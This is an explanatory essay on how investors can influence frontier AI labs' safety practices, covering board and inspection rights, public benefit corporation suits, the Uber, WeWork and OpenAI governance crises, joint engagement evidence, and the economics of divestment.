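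The investor who leads a funding round often gets a board seat. Under the standard voting agreement, the other shareholders promise to vote for the investor's nominee, usually for as long as the investor keeps a minimum number of shares. Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital joined Anthropic's board in 2023, when Spark led a round.

A board seat is the most useful of these rights for an investor who cares about safety, because a director can question management about any subject and vote on how the company responds. But the director has one vote among several and owes duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, so she cannot simply carry out the investor's instructions. She also usually cannot publish what she learns.

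An observer attends board meetings and receives the papers but has no vote. The model documents let the company exclude observers to protect legal advice or trade secrets, or because of a conflict of interest. A lab could often use one of those grounds to exclude an observer when its board discusses an unreleased model. Microsoft received an observer seat at OpenAI after the crisis of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the two companies' relationship.

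### Information and inspection

The model investors' rights agreement entitles "major investors", who own at least an agreed number of shares, to regular accounts, a budget and a list of shareholders. They can also visit the company and question its officers about its finances. The company can withhold trade secrets and can deny competitors access. Investors might learn from the budget how much a lab spends on safety staff, but the standard terms do not entitle them to test results or incident reports. These rights normally end when the company goes public.

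Delaware law separately gives every shareholder, however small their stake, a right to inspect certain records. The shareholder must send a written demand under oath that describes the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity. The purpose must reasonably relate to the person's interest as a shareholder, and the records must specifically relate to the purpose. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order the inspection.

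This right used to reach further. Courts let shareholders see emails and text messages, Mondaq explains, and asked only for a "credible basis" to suspect wrongdoing. The legislature narrowed it in March 2025, and the new version covers demands made after 17 February of that year, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Besides the lists of shareholders and their holdings, the Delaware Code now limits most inspections to a closed list of records:

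- the charter and bylaws;
- minutes of board and committee meetings, and the materials directors received in connection with actions they took;
- the past three years' annual accounts, minutes of shareholder meetings and general messages to shareholders;
- contracts that give shareholders special powers over the company;
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers.

Emails between researchers are not on the list. Test results are on it only if they went to the board or a committee in connection with an action it took, so results from a briefing that led to no action may not be covered. If the company kept no minutes, the court can order it to produce substitutes. Otherwise, a shareholder who wants records beyond the list must show a compelling need and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the specific records are necessary and essential. Cooley (2025), another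 law firm, notes that the "compelling need" exception might eventually become so broad that the rule has little effect, but an investor planning a demand now would be wise not to rely on that.

Directors have a much wider right to examine company records. They can see records beyond those on the list for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and the company has to prove that a director's purpose is improper. An investor with a director on a lab's board could therefore learn about raw test results through that director, an option mostly unavailable to other shareholders, although the director would still owe the lab confidentiality.

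Shareholders have used inspection rights in cases involving harm to the public. According to Fox Rothschild, a law firm that follows the court, a county pension fund and others sought documents from AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, and the court ordered the company to produce board-level documents about opioid investigations. The worst harm fell on people who became addicted, but the investigations also threatened the company, which gave shareholders a proper purpose. The case predates the 2025 changes, but the new law still lets shareholders inspect board documents.

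An investor in a lab would do best to tie its demand to possible wrongdoing or loss at the company. The demand would be strongest after an incident that may have broken the law, and weakest if it rested on a general fear of future models. Anthropic, for example, has a safety and risk committee. KSL names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A shareholder with reason to think the board had ignored warnings could ask for that committee's minutes.

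Anthropic could black out unrelated passages and require shareholders to keep the documents confidential, so the documents might help in a lawsuit but not in a public campaign. Private companies often ask employees and small investors to waive their inspection rights. People who invested through a special-purpose vehicle usually lack these rights because the vehicle is the shareholder.

### Suits over the public benefit

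Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation must give all its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it is pursuing its purpose. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses the standards and need not publish the statement unless the charter or bylaws require it. OpenAI Group became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its first statement should be due by October 2027.

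Shareholders can also sue if directors neglect their duty to balance competing interests. In a private company, the claimants must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. At the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March 2026 round, that would be about $17 billion. Microsoft could meet the threshold alone, but most pension funds would fall far short.

Listing makes such a suit far easier to start. Shareholders of a listed company need to hold 2% of its stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's shares closed at about $97 on their first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At that price, about 20,600 shares would have met the $2 million threshold, whereas a 2% stake would have cost about $26 billion. When a lab lists, an early investor may lose its contractual rights, but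 small institutions gain a realistic chance to sue.

A shareholder who can sue may still find it hard to win. A director satisfies the balancing duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a lab's directors read a report about a model's risks, discuss it and decide that the benefits justify release. A shareholder who sues because they chose badly will probably lose. The shareholder's case is stronger if the directors never asked for the report, because their decision was then uninformed.

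Directors also face little financial risk. Unless the charter says otherwise, a failure to balance by a director with no conflict of interest does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that shield directors from damages. A successful claimant might get only a declaration or an order to reconsider.

Even so, investors in ordinary companies have weaker rights. In 2024 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit by James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder who argued that the company's directors should consider harm to the rest of a diversified investor's portfolio. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, which lets a listed company bar shareholders who own less than 3% of its shares from suing on its behalf.

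### Which contracts are public

Anthropic's listing made many of its contracts public. Rijo counts 33 exhibits, including the charter documents, an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement, and agreements concerning the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, so outsiders cannot see the revenue targets that some of Google's money depends on, or the amount of computing capacity that some of Amazon's money depends on.

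One of the contracts available to read shows how a backer can write a financial penalty into its funding terms. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes as payment for leased chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but the rate rises to 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period. If the higher rate applied to the full $42 billion, Anthropic would pay about $1.7 billion more a year. A lender could use a similar term to charge a lab more interest if it broke a safety commitment.

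OpenAI has not published its agreements with investors. Anyone can get a Delaware company's charter from the state, but side agreements are private, so outsiders cannot tell which of OpenAI's investors have vetoes, board observers or special access to information. They may learn more if OpenAI goes public, which The Paypers reports could happen as early as 2027.

Formal rights may also matter less than they appear to. In three well-known disputes, investors got much of what they wanted from a founder or board they could not simply outvote.

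### Uber in 2017

Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, owned shares with extra votes and had powerful allies on the board. By June 2017, Uber was in serious trouble. Susan Fowler, a former engineer, had written publicly about sexual harassment there. Waymo, Google's sister company, was suing Uber over trade secrets, and journalists had revealed that Uber used software to avoid city inspectors.

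On 20 June, two partners from Benchmark, a venture firm with a board seat, met Kalanick in a Chicago hotel. They gave him a letter in which five large investors demanded his immediate resignation. The five had about 40% of the votes, which was not enough to remove him on their own. But they could make the split public, and he would have found it hard to raise money or list the company over their objections. He resigned within hours but remained a director.

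Benchmark sued Kalanick in August to recover a veto it had given up in 2016, when it consented to a change that let him fill three new board seats. He had taken one of the seats himself after resigning. Benchmark argued that he had hidden serious misconduct when he obtained its consent. At the end of August the judge sent the case to private arbitration, and in September Kalanick used the disputed power to appoint two more directors.

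An investment by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, ended the dispute. SoftBank was negotiating to buy a large stake in Uber, and Uber's board tied the deal to governance changes, including one vote per share. Kalanick lost his extra votes when the deal closed in January 2018, and Benchmark dropped its suit.

Publicity and joint pressure from the investors led Kalanick to resign. The investors' legal rights helped, since he could not ignore 40% of the votes, but they never had to cast those votes. The suit gave Benchmark something to trade, though it produced no judgment in the firm's favour. Employees acted both against Kalanick and for him. Fowler's account had started the crisis, but after he resigned more than 1,000 employees signed a petition for his return.

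### WeWork in 2019

Adam Neumann, who co-founded the office-rental company WeWork, had firmer control of it than Kalanick had of Uber. His shares carried 20 votes each when WeWork filed for a listing in August 2019, and he could have replaced directors who opposed him. Investors had valued the company at $47 billion that January.

The filing showed public investors WeWork's heavy losses and Neumann's private dealings with the company, and they balked. WeWork cut his shares to ten votes each and considered a valuation below $20 billion, but still could not attract enough buyers and postponed the listing in mid-September. As a result, it also lost a $6 billion bank loan that depended on raising at least $3 billion from the listing.

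SoftBank, WeWork's largest outside investor, then pressed Neumann to step down, and some directors agreed. On 24 September he gave up the chief executive's job and accepted a further cut in his voting power, to three votes a share. By October WeWork was weeks from running out of cash, and SoftBank agreed to a rescue that included $5 billion of new debt. Neumann left the board under a deal that offered him well over $1 billion, mostly for his shares.

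Neumann gave up control of WeWork almost entirely because the company needed capital. He could have won a shareholder vote, but he would have kept control of a company that couldn't pay its bills. The bad publicity mattered mainly because it scared off prospective funders. A lab that spends heavily on chips could end up in a similar position, but only if it lost several sources of funding at once.

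### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's investors had the weakest rights of the three groups. They had no vote on the nonprofit's board, and their agreement with its subsidiary included advice to think of the investment as something like a donation.

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of this only shortly before the public. Over the weekend Microsoft and other investors, including the venture firm Thrive Capital, pressed for his return. Some investors consulted lawyers about suing the board. The directors refused to reinstate him and on Sunday night chose another interim chief executive.

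Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new research group, and that colleagues could join them. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board that included only one of the directors who had dismissed him.

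The employees decided the outcome, because OpenAI would have been worth little without them. No investor used a legal right to restore Altman, but investors made the employees' threat to leave believable, since Microsoft had the money, the computing power and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. Staff also had a financial reason to side with investors, because Altman's dismissal put in doubt a deal led by Thrive that would let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

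### Why safety practice is harder to change

Investors can tell within a day whether a chief executive has left, but a promise to test models more thoroughly takes months to carry out, and an outside investor may never see whether the lab kept it. Investors would also find it harder to agree on a safety demand. Those at Uber and WeWork united because the founders were endangering the value of their shares. A safety measure that delays a profitable release would cost an AI lab's investors money, so some would probably take the lab's side.

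Dangerous practices can survive the removal of a founder, and even get worse, as they did at Uber. Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick as chief executive in late summer 2017. That autumn Uber reduced the number of people supervising each self-driving test car from two to one. In March 2018 one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators faulted the supervisor, who had been looking at her phone, and also found that Uber's self-driving unit had inadequate procedures for managing safety risks. The five investors had not complained about those procedures, so the crash does not show that they would have failed if they had tried to change them.

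At OpenAI, investors helped to defeat the board responsible for the company's mission after it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. People still disagree about how far safety was involved. A law firm reviewed the dismissal for the new board and concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, a director who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. If she is right, safety was part of the reason for the distrust. Either way, OpenAI's directors now know that most of the staff could leave if the board dismisses a chief executive, and they may hesitate even when they have good safety reasons.

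## Public statements and joint engagement

The five investors who forced out Uber's Travis Kalanick made two separate choices. They signed one letter instead of writing five, and they delivered it to him in private instead of publishing it. Escalation ladders tend to blur these choices. ShareAction puts joint meetings and public criticism in the same step, although an investor can do either without the other. The Uber investors acted together and privately, and other investors have chosen the other three combinations:

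- Alone and in private: a large asset manager outside the UK told Tilba and colleagues that it had not joined Climate Action 100+, an investor coalition on climate change, because its own conversations with companies were working well enough.
- Alone and in public: SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, criticised what SpaceX's listing documents left out about xAI. It owned no SpaceX stock, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.
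- Together and in public: the heads of three large American public pension systems published a joint letter to SpaceX in May 2026, a month before it listed.

Investors have more influence when they act together, but they first have to agree on what they want. Public statements bring in people outside the company, but they make it harder for management to concede without embarrassment.

### When joint engagement is an escalation

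ShareAction doubts that joint engagement is an escalation if the group won't go further, and an example shows why. Suppose an investor with 0.1% of the votes writes to ask a company to let outsiders test its models, and the company ignores the letter. The investor then recruits 99 others of the same size, giving the group 10% of the votes. The company risks an embarrassing result if they are willing to vote against the chair. But if they have agreed only to sign letters, it can ignore the second letter almost as safely as the first, though it has learned that the request has wider support.

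Many asset managers see joint engagement as an escalation in itself, and about 80% of those in the survey by Tilba and colleagues had used it as one. The interviews suggest that investors turned to it when they owned too little of a company, or had too few staff, to press the company alone. Joining a group was a step up for these investors because the company had little reason to listen to them before. But ShareAction's test is the better guide to how the company will respond, since it depends on what the group will do next. The survey figure doesn't show how many of these groups had a next step in mind.

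Investors acting as a group can also request changes that a company would refuse to make alone for fear of losing ground to competitors. ShareAction describes a proposal from the Shareholder Commons, an American nonprofit, in which investors agree on minimum standards for an industry, ask several companies to adopt them, and announce that they will vote against directors at companies that refuse. This would suit AI labs, each of which can argue that it would fall behind if it alone delayed a release for testing. But outside investors would almost certainly lose such a vote at every lab that holds one.

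### Why a group needs a leader

The best evidence on joint engagement comes from campaigns that the PRI coordinated. In *Coordinated Engagements*, Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2026) studied 31 of these campaigns, which began between 2007 and 2015 and in which 224 investment organisations approached 960 listed companies in 63 countries about environmental and social issues. The average engagement involved 26 investors and took about two years, and most stayed private.

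The PRI recorded whether each engagement succeeded, often by scoring the company's policies and disclosures before and after. Of the 1,077 engagements with a recorded result, 52.7% succeeded. The success rate was 72.6% when the group had at least one lead investor and 32.8% when all members had equal responsibility. After adjusting for differences between companies and between groups, the researchers estimated that having a leader raised the chance of success by 23 to 31 percentage points.

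The groups succeeded despite holding few votes. Those with a leader owned about 1.4% of the company on average, those without one owned about 1.3%, and a typical member owned about 0.06%. With stakes that small, members are tempted to free-ride. Appointing a leader makes one investor responsible for contacting the company, organising the group and reporting on progress. The leader's effort also shows the other members that a well-informed investor thinks the engagement is worthwhile.

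Only 90 of the 224 investors ever led an engagement. Investors were 22 percentage points more likely to lead if the company was in their own country, and also more likely if they owned a larger stake. Groups succeeded more often when the leader came from the company's country or had a strong reputation. Clients tended to give leaders more money to manage after successful engagements.

By contrast, the size of an investor's stake didn't affect whether it joined a group. Investors that had taken part in earlier engagements were less likely to join another. Dimson and colleagues suspect that some had joined once to look active, which supports ShareAction's doubts about counting participation as escalation.

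The PRI decided which projects would have leaders, so the result is not just due to keen investors choosing easy targets. However, it phased leaders in and used them in almost every project from mid-2012. Companies may have become more receptive over the same years, and the researchers could not fully separate the two effects. Success also depended heavily on what investors requested. Every engagement in a project on climate lobbying succeeded, while every one in a project on forest disclosure failed because the companies lacked the data. A company could improve its score by publishing a policy without changing much in practice.

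In their earlier study of one large investor, the same researchers found an even bigger gap. That investor succeeded in 45.2% of its environmental and social engagements when it worked with others and in 2.8% when it worked alone. Joint work probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because investors may reserve it for requests they expect to win.

Frontier labs differ from the companies in the PRI projects, which spent less on research than similar companies did. The evidence on leaders suggests that an American investor with a large stake would be the natural choice to lead joint engagement at OpenAI or Anthropic. But such an investor would probably also want to stay on good terms with the lab, and a smaller investor might find it easier to lead a campaign that annoys management.

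Nearly half of the asset managers Tilba and colleagues interviewed had reservations about joint engagement. Some large managers thought they had enough influence on their own, while some small ones didn't want to share valuable research with competitors. Others worried about antagonising a company's management. In the United States, investors who agree to act together to influence a company may have to disclose themselves as a group, while British and European rules are more permissive. ShareAction accepts that competition law complicates joint engagement but thinks some investors use it as an excuse.

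### The coalition for ethical AI

The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI shows what a large group of investors can achieve without much of a threat. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that scores large companies on their contribution to social goals, convened the coalition and published its progress report, *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). The coalition began contacting companies in September 2022 with 32 investors. By November 2025 it had 64, which together managed $11.3 trillion, along with 14 civil society groups. The asset managers Fidelity International, Boston Common, Candriam and Amundi lead the investors.

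At first the coalition asked 44 technology companies to publish principles for ethical AI. In 2024 it expanded its requests to four:

- publish ethical principles for developing, using or buying AI;
- set up strong oversight of AI within the company;
- explain how the principles affect particular products and services;
- assess AI's effects on human rights, especially in high-risk uses.

According to World Benchmarking Alliance (2024), the coalition planned to approach all 200 companies in the organisation's technology benchmark. By late 2025 it had selected about 80, though published totals range from 76 to 81.

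Of 76 companies, 52 responded, counting bare acknowledgements, and 31 agreed to a virtual meeting. Microsoft gave investors detailed information and access to its chief responsible AI officer. Alphabet and Amazon did little more than acknowledge the investors' messages, and the coalition lists Meta as unresponsive. These companies could ignore investors managing $11.3 trillion because any one company's shares are a small part of that total.

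The coalition's clearest success came in its first phase, when 19 of the 44 companies published their first AI principles within about a year and a half. Some companies privately told the coalition that its pressure had prompted or hastened this. But ChatGPT was released two months after the coalition started, and many companies would have published something about AI anyway. The World Benchmarking Alliance itself describes principles as a "safe" disclosure. Companies have been much slower to publish assessments of AI's effects on human rights, and Sustainable Investor reports that the 200 technology companies in a later benchmark also disclosed little about them.

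The coalition approached Alphabet and Meta, which develop frontier models themselves, and Microsoft and Amazon, which own stakes in private or formerly private labs. It did not approach OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Its membership would have made the private labs harder to reach, because its list of members does not include Baillie Gifford, BlackRock, T. Rowe Price or Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which all invested in Anthropic in September 2025. The World Benchmarking Alliance suggests that investors in listed companies could advise on campaigns aimed at AI start-ups they have no direct influence over.

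Other investor discussions of AI have also focused on listed companies. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws on 60 interviews and six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries. Most roundtable participants came from stewardship teams that deal with listed shares.

After three years of outreach, the World Benchmarking Alliance called for "smart escalation strategies", including formal talks with boards and shareholder resolutions. It also suggested naming companies that didn't respond, and named them in the same report. Microsoft is probably the best place to try a resolution because no founder controls the vote, but it has also cooperated more than any other large American company. Meta ignored the coalition, and a resolution there cannot pass without Mark Zuckerberg's support.

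### Public letters about the frontier labs

The most prominent investor letters about a frontier lab's owner went to SpaceX before its listing. *Letter to SpaceX re* (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026) was signed by representatives of New York City's pension systems, New York State's retirement fund and CalPERS, the Californian public pension fund. Together these funds managed more than $1 trillion. They wrote partly as future shareholders, because their index funds would have to buy SpaceX once it joined the major American indices.

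The signatories asked for one vote per share, or at least an end to shares with extra votes within seven years. They also wanted a mostly independent board, a separate chair and chief executive, and the right to take shareholder claims to court instead of arbitration. They asked that large deals with Elon Musk's other companies require approval from independent directors and outside shareholders. They cited SpaceX's purchase of xAI as an example of such a deal, but made no requests about the safety of xAI's models.

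Thirteen public finance officials and investors signed the Council of Institutional Investors' June letter to SpaceX. The Comptroller of Maryland's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers Urging SpaceX* (2026) shows that SpaceX's amended filing still contained most of the terms that the first group had opposed, including extra votes for Class B shares and compulsory arbitration. Both groups asked for a meeting. SpaceX listed that month with unequal voting rights and raised a record sum. The letters therefore failed on their main request and did not deter enough buyers to matter.

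No investor in OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have published a comparable letter about safety in 2025 or 2026. The prominent open letters about safety and the labs' missions came from current and former employees:

- Former OpenAI employees appealed to California's attorney general over the company's planned change of form, as Fortune reported.
- Former OpenAI employees also wrote to SpaceX's investors about xAI's safety record, according to WIRED's *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn That xAI’s Poor Safety Record Could Complicate SpaceX’s*. They wanted SpaceX to disclose whether xAI would keep developing frontier models and, if so, to publish a safety plan.
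- In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help plan a slowdown in AI development, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

Each group wrote about what it knew best: the pension funds asked for better shareholder rights, and the employees asked for changes in how companies develop AI. Employees may have seen a lab's tests and internal arguments, and researchers are usually harder for a lab to replace than shareholders. Two of the three groups of employees also appealed to public officials, who can impose conditions that investors cannot. The letter to SpaceX's investors could have helped the pension funds because it linked weak safety practices to lawsuits and regulation, risks the funds could raise on behalf of their own clients.

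### Going public at an unlisted lab

Public criticism puts less pressure on a lab whose shares aren't publicly traded. At a listed company, directors can see within minutes whether a large investor's complaint has hurt the share price. OpenAI isn't listed, so its directors may not learn what investors think until the company next sells shares.

An existing investor in an unlisted lab also has more reason to keep quiet. The lab may leave the investor out of the next funding round, and confidentiality terms may stop it from publishing what it knows. Suppose an investor learns from a confidential budget that a lab has halved its spending on safety staff. It could say publicly that it is worried about safety, but it could not give the figure to back this up. SOC was freer to criticise SpaceX because it owned no stock, but it had to rely on public information.

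Some investors speak to journalists anonymously instead, as Anthropic investors did during the Pentagon dispute. This protects their relationship with the lab, but readers can't tell whether the critic owns 5% of the company or almost nothing. The lab can also dismiss the complaint as one unhappy person's opinion.

An attributed statement can still hurt an unlisted lab because customers, employees and regulators will hear it. A bank choosing between two models might ask for more evidence of testing from a lab whose own shareholder had called its testing inadequate. Researchers who already had doubts might become more willing to raise them or leave. If an OpenAI investor complained that directors had put revenue ahead of safety, the attorneys general of Delaware and California would have a particular reason to look into it, because OpenAI promised them that its directors would consider only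 the mission on safety questions.

Public statements also reach future buyers of the shares. WeWork had to abandon its 2019 listing when public investors lost confidence, but SpaceX's buyers accepted the terms that the pension funds had criticised. OpenAI had not listed by December 2026, so pension funds still had time to write to it as future index investors. Funds that own no OpenAI shares would not risk breaking confidentiality terms or losing a place in a funding round. They could ask for what the SpaceX letters left out, such as regular reports on safety testing.

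## Refusing new money, selling and exclusion

Pension funds that write to OpenAI before it lists can also decide whether to give it money. ShareAction puts decisions of this kind in the last two steps of its ladder. People often call them all "divestment", but they affect a company in different ways:

- Declining a primary sale. In a primary sale, the company issues new shares and keeps the proceeds. An investor who stays out leaves it with less money, unless somebody else buys.
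- Selling existing shares. This is a secondary sale, in which the buyer pays the previous holder and the company receives nothing.
- Exclusion. The investor adopts a rule against holding a company or a type of company. The rule may force a sale now, and it keeps the investor out of later rounds.
- Threatening any of these. As with a private letter, the effect depends on whether the company expects the investor to go through with it.

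Only declining a primary sale withholds money from the company directly.

### The sale of FTX's Anthropic shares

One well-known sale of a lab's shares was meant to raise cash for creditors and had no stewardship purpose. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its affiliates had invested about $500 million in Anthropic before FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. By early 2024 the stake was nearly 8% of the company. FTX's administrators sold the shares that year for about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer belonged to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund.

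Anthropic neither gained nor lost money from the sale of FTX's stake in the company. The shares reportedly carried no votes, so the sale didn't affect control either. Private companies' contracts often let them refuse a buyer or buy the shares first, and CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for the FTX stake.

The sale also gives an idea of what leaving can cost. Investors valued Anthropic at about $18 billion in early 2024 and about $1.1 trillion at its listing in November 2026. The value of each old share rose much less than sixtyfold, because the company issued many new ones. Even so, an investor who had sold over safety concerns in 2024 would have given up a huge profit, probably to a buyer who cared less about safety.

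### Selling and the cost of capital

A secondary sale can still hurt a company indirectly. If enough investors sell, the share price falls until other people find the shares attractive. These buyers expect a higher return, which raises the company's cost of capital, the return that investors require. The company then has to sell a larger stake to raise the same sum, and some projects are no longer worthwhile.

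Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate that divestment has a tiny effect on the targeted companies' cost of capital. The effect depends on how much capital avoids those companies, what fraction of all companies investors target, and how closely the targeted companies' returns follow everyone else's. In the United States, socially conscious investing makes up less than 2% of stock market wealth and targets about a quarter of companies. Under those conditions, they estimate that divestment raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), or $660,000 a year on $15 billion of capital.

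A textbook formula with the same three ingredients helps to explain the low figure. If the targeted companies are about as volatile as the market, the extra return their shares must offer is:

*k* × *d* × (1 − *ρ*²) × *f* / (1 − *f*)

Here *f* is the fraction of capital that avoids the targeted companies, *d* is their share of the market, *ρ* is the correlation between their returns and those of other companies, and *k* is the extra return investors want for holding shares instead of safe bonds. With *f* at 2%, *d* at 25%, *k* at 6% and *ρ* assumed to be 0.93, the result is about 0.4 basis points. The result is small because the correlation is high, so investors who take on more of the targeted shares add little risk to their portfolios.

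The final fraction, *f* / (1 − *f*), is 0.02 when investors holding 2% of capital stay away, 1 when they hold half and 4 when they hold 80%. Berk and van Binsbergen find that socially responsible investors would need to make up more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

Share prices seem to support their argument. They studied companies that joined or left the index followed by the world's largest social index fund, and found little effect on prices. *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment* cites a 1999 study by Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, which found that the boycott of apartheid South Africa had no discernible effect on the value of companies with ties to the country. Campaigns may still work through stigma, which these price studies don't capture well.

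The estimate assumes a large market with close substitutes for every share. A private lab sells its shares to a much smaller group, since few investors can invest a billion dollars. If half of that group refused, the final fraction would be 1 instead of 0.02. A single lab's value may also follow the rest of the market less closely than the value of a large group of companies does, which would increase the effect further.

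But Berk and van Binsbergen also doubt that refusing new money to a profitable project achieves much, because other investors will step in. They see more promise in paying for useful projects that would otherwise lose money. By that reasoning, a fund might do more good by financing safety research that no lab would pay for than by declining to join a popular funding round.

### Selling compared with voting

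*Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020) examines whether investors who dislike pollution should sell their shares in polluters or keep them and vote. In the model, some investors are purely selfish, while others give some weight to everyone's welfare. If 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of companies clean up, because selfish investors buy more shares when the price falls. When investors care about others roughly as much as people do in experiments, none sell unless the pollution is extremely harmful.

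Voting does much better in the model, which assumes that each shareholder votes as if her vote will decide the result. Suppose a safety measure would cost a company $100 million and spare other people $300 million of harm, for a net benefit of $200 million. A shareholder who weights that benefit at 1% values it at $2 million. If she owns a millionth of the company, the measure costs her $100, so she votes for it. A founder who cares just as much but owns 10% of the company would lose $10 million, so he votes against it.

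If most investors care even slightly about others, voting produces the best outcome for society. The published version, *Exit versus Voice* (2022), adds that selling is more effective than voting if most investors are purely selfish, though neither generally produces the best outcome.

The case for voting depends on small, diversified shareholders having enough votes to win. Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge that engagement may be infeasible when a company is privately held or one person, such as Mark Zuckerberg, has most of the votes. OpenAI's investors don't elect its directors, and founders can outvote everyone else at Anthropic and SpaceX. The people who decide may therefore be those with the most money to lose.

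The model still gives reason to doubt that selling works with these companies. If a worried investor sells OpenAI shares cheaply, an unworried one has more reason to buy them. Broccardo and colleagues do think exit campaigns are better than voting at changing people's values, but warn that such campaigns can succeed whether or not their goals are good for society.

### Rewarding a company that changes

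An investor who excludes a company whatever it does gives it no reason to improve. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2022) compares exclusion with conditional investment, in which the investor buys if the company reforms. An April 2023 version called a similar approach "tilting". In an article for the PRI, Edmans and colleagues argue that investors who want to link a chief executive's pay to the company's conduct should want to link their own money to it too.

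Conditional investment may increase harm, because the reformed company gets more capital and expands. The investor in the model also cannot commit to future trades. Suppose a fund would earn 10 by investing, and the money would let the company do harm of 20 if it doesn't reform or 8 if it does. The fund multiplies the harm by its level of concern and invests only if the result is below 10.

| Fund's level of concern | If the company doesn't reform | If the company reforms | Incentive to reform |
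|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Invests, since 6 is below 10 | Invests, since 2.4 is below 10 | None; the money comes anyway |
| 0.8 | Refuses, since 16 is above 10 | Invests, since 6.4 is below 10 | Yes, if the money is worth more than the reform costs |
| 1.5 | Refuses, since 30 is above 10 | Refuses, since 12 is above 10 | None; the money never comes |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the paper's finding that companies reform only when the investor's concern is moderate. A very worried investor might promise to buy after a reform, but the company can foresee that the investor will still refuse. An investor who considers all frontier AI development unacceptable therefore has little to offer a lab in return for better testing.

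In a private funding round, an investor can solve the commitment problem by signing a contract to pay a second instalment once outsiders have tested a model. Some of Google's and Amazon's money for Anthropic already depends on commercial targets. For a court to enforce a similar safety condition, the contract would have to specify the test, the tester and the deadline precisely.

The model also contains only one company, whereas a real investor who withholds money from one lab may help a less careful competitor. Edmans and colleagues also find that more disclosure can discourage reform, because managers care about the share price, which then reflects the cost of reform more fully. This is less of a concern at an unlisted lab, at least between funding rounds.

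A case in the Financial Reporting Council's guide to the 2026 Code resembles conditional investment. From 2019, an asset manager for the Arts Council Retirement Plan pressed China Mengniu Dairy over deforestation and its climate strategy. The manager voted against the chair, put the company on its divestment list in 2020 and kept talking to it. Mengniu later adopted a deforestation policy and committed to carbon neutrality by 2050, and the manager let its funds hold the shares again. The pension plan's account gives the investor's side, and Mengniu may have had other reasons to change.

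ShareAction similarly recommends that asset managers tell a company why they are selling, since the company may not otherwise know, and what would persuade them to invest again.

The investor must also be able to tell real reform from promises. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026) distinguishes companies' sustainable aspirations from their performance and concludes that tilting can help when investors aim it at the right aspect of sustainability. An investor could easily reward a lab for publishing a safety policy, but the policy would not prove that staff followed it.

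### What investors think of selling

Six of the nine asset owners that Tilba and colleagues interviewed said they would sell to escalate an engagement, while others objected that selling passes the problem to somebody else. The share of managers who had actually sold for this reason was much smaller, at six of 18, but the owners were only describing what they would do.

One small British manager had a policy of selling automatically if a company didn't make the change it wanted. A strategy director at a large manager outside the UK called selling "engagement with consequences". The head of responsible investment at another large manager disagreed: "If you're divesting, it means that your stewardship failed along the road." Most preferred to keep engaging. Some screened out companies before investing, but Tilba and colleagues found limited and mixed evidence on exclusions.

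ShareAction argues that investors who fear losing influence already accept having none over companies they choose not to buy, so they should be willing to give up influence that isn't working. This is a good argument, but it is weaker for a shareholder in a private lab, who may also be giving up information rights and a place in future funding rounds.

### Norway's exclusions

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, often called the Oil Fund, is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund and the best-known user of ethical exclusions. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages it. An independent Council on Ethics has traditionally recommended which companies to exclude, and the bank has made the final decision.

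In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions from the country's sovereign wealth fund. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet because of their services to Israel. The fund could therefore have had to sell the AI labs' main listed backers for reasons unrelated to the safety of the labs' models.

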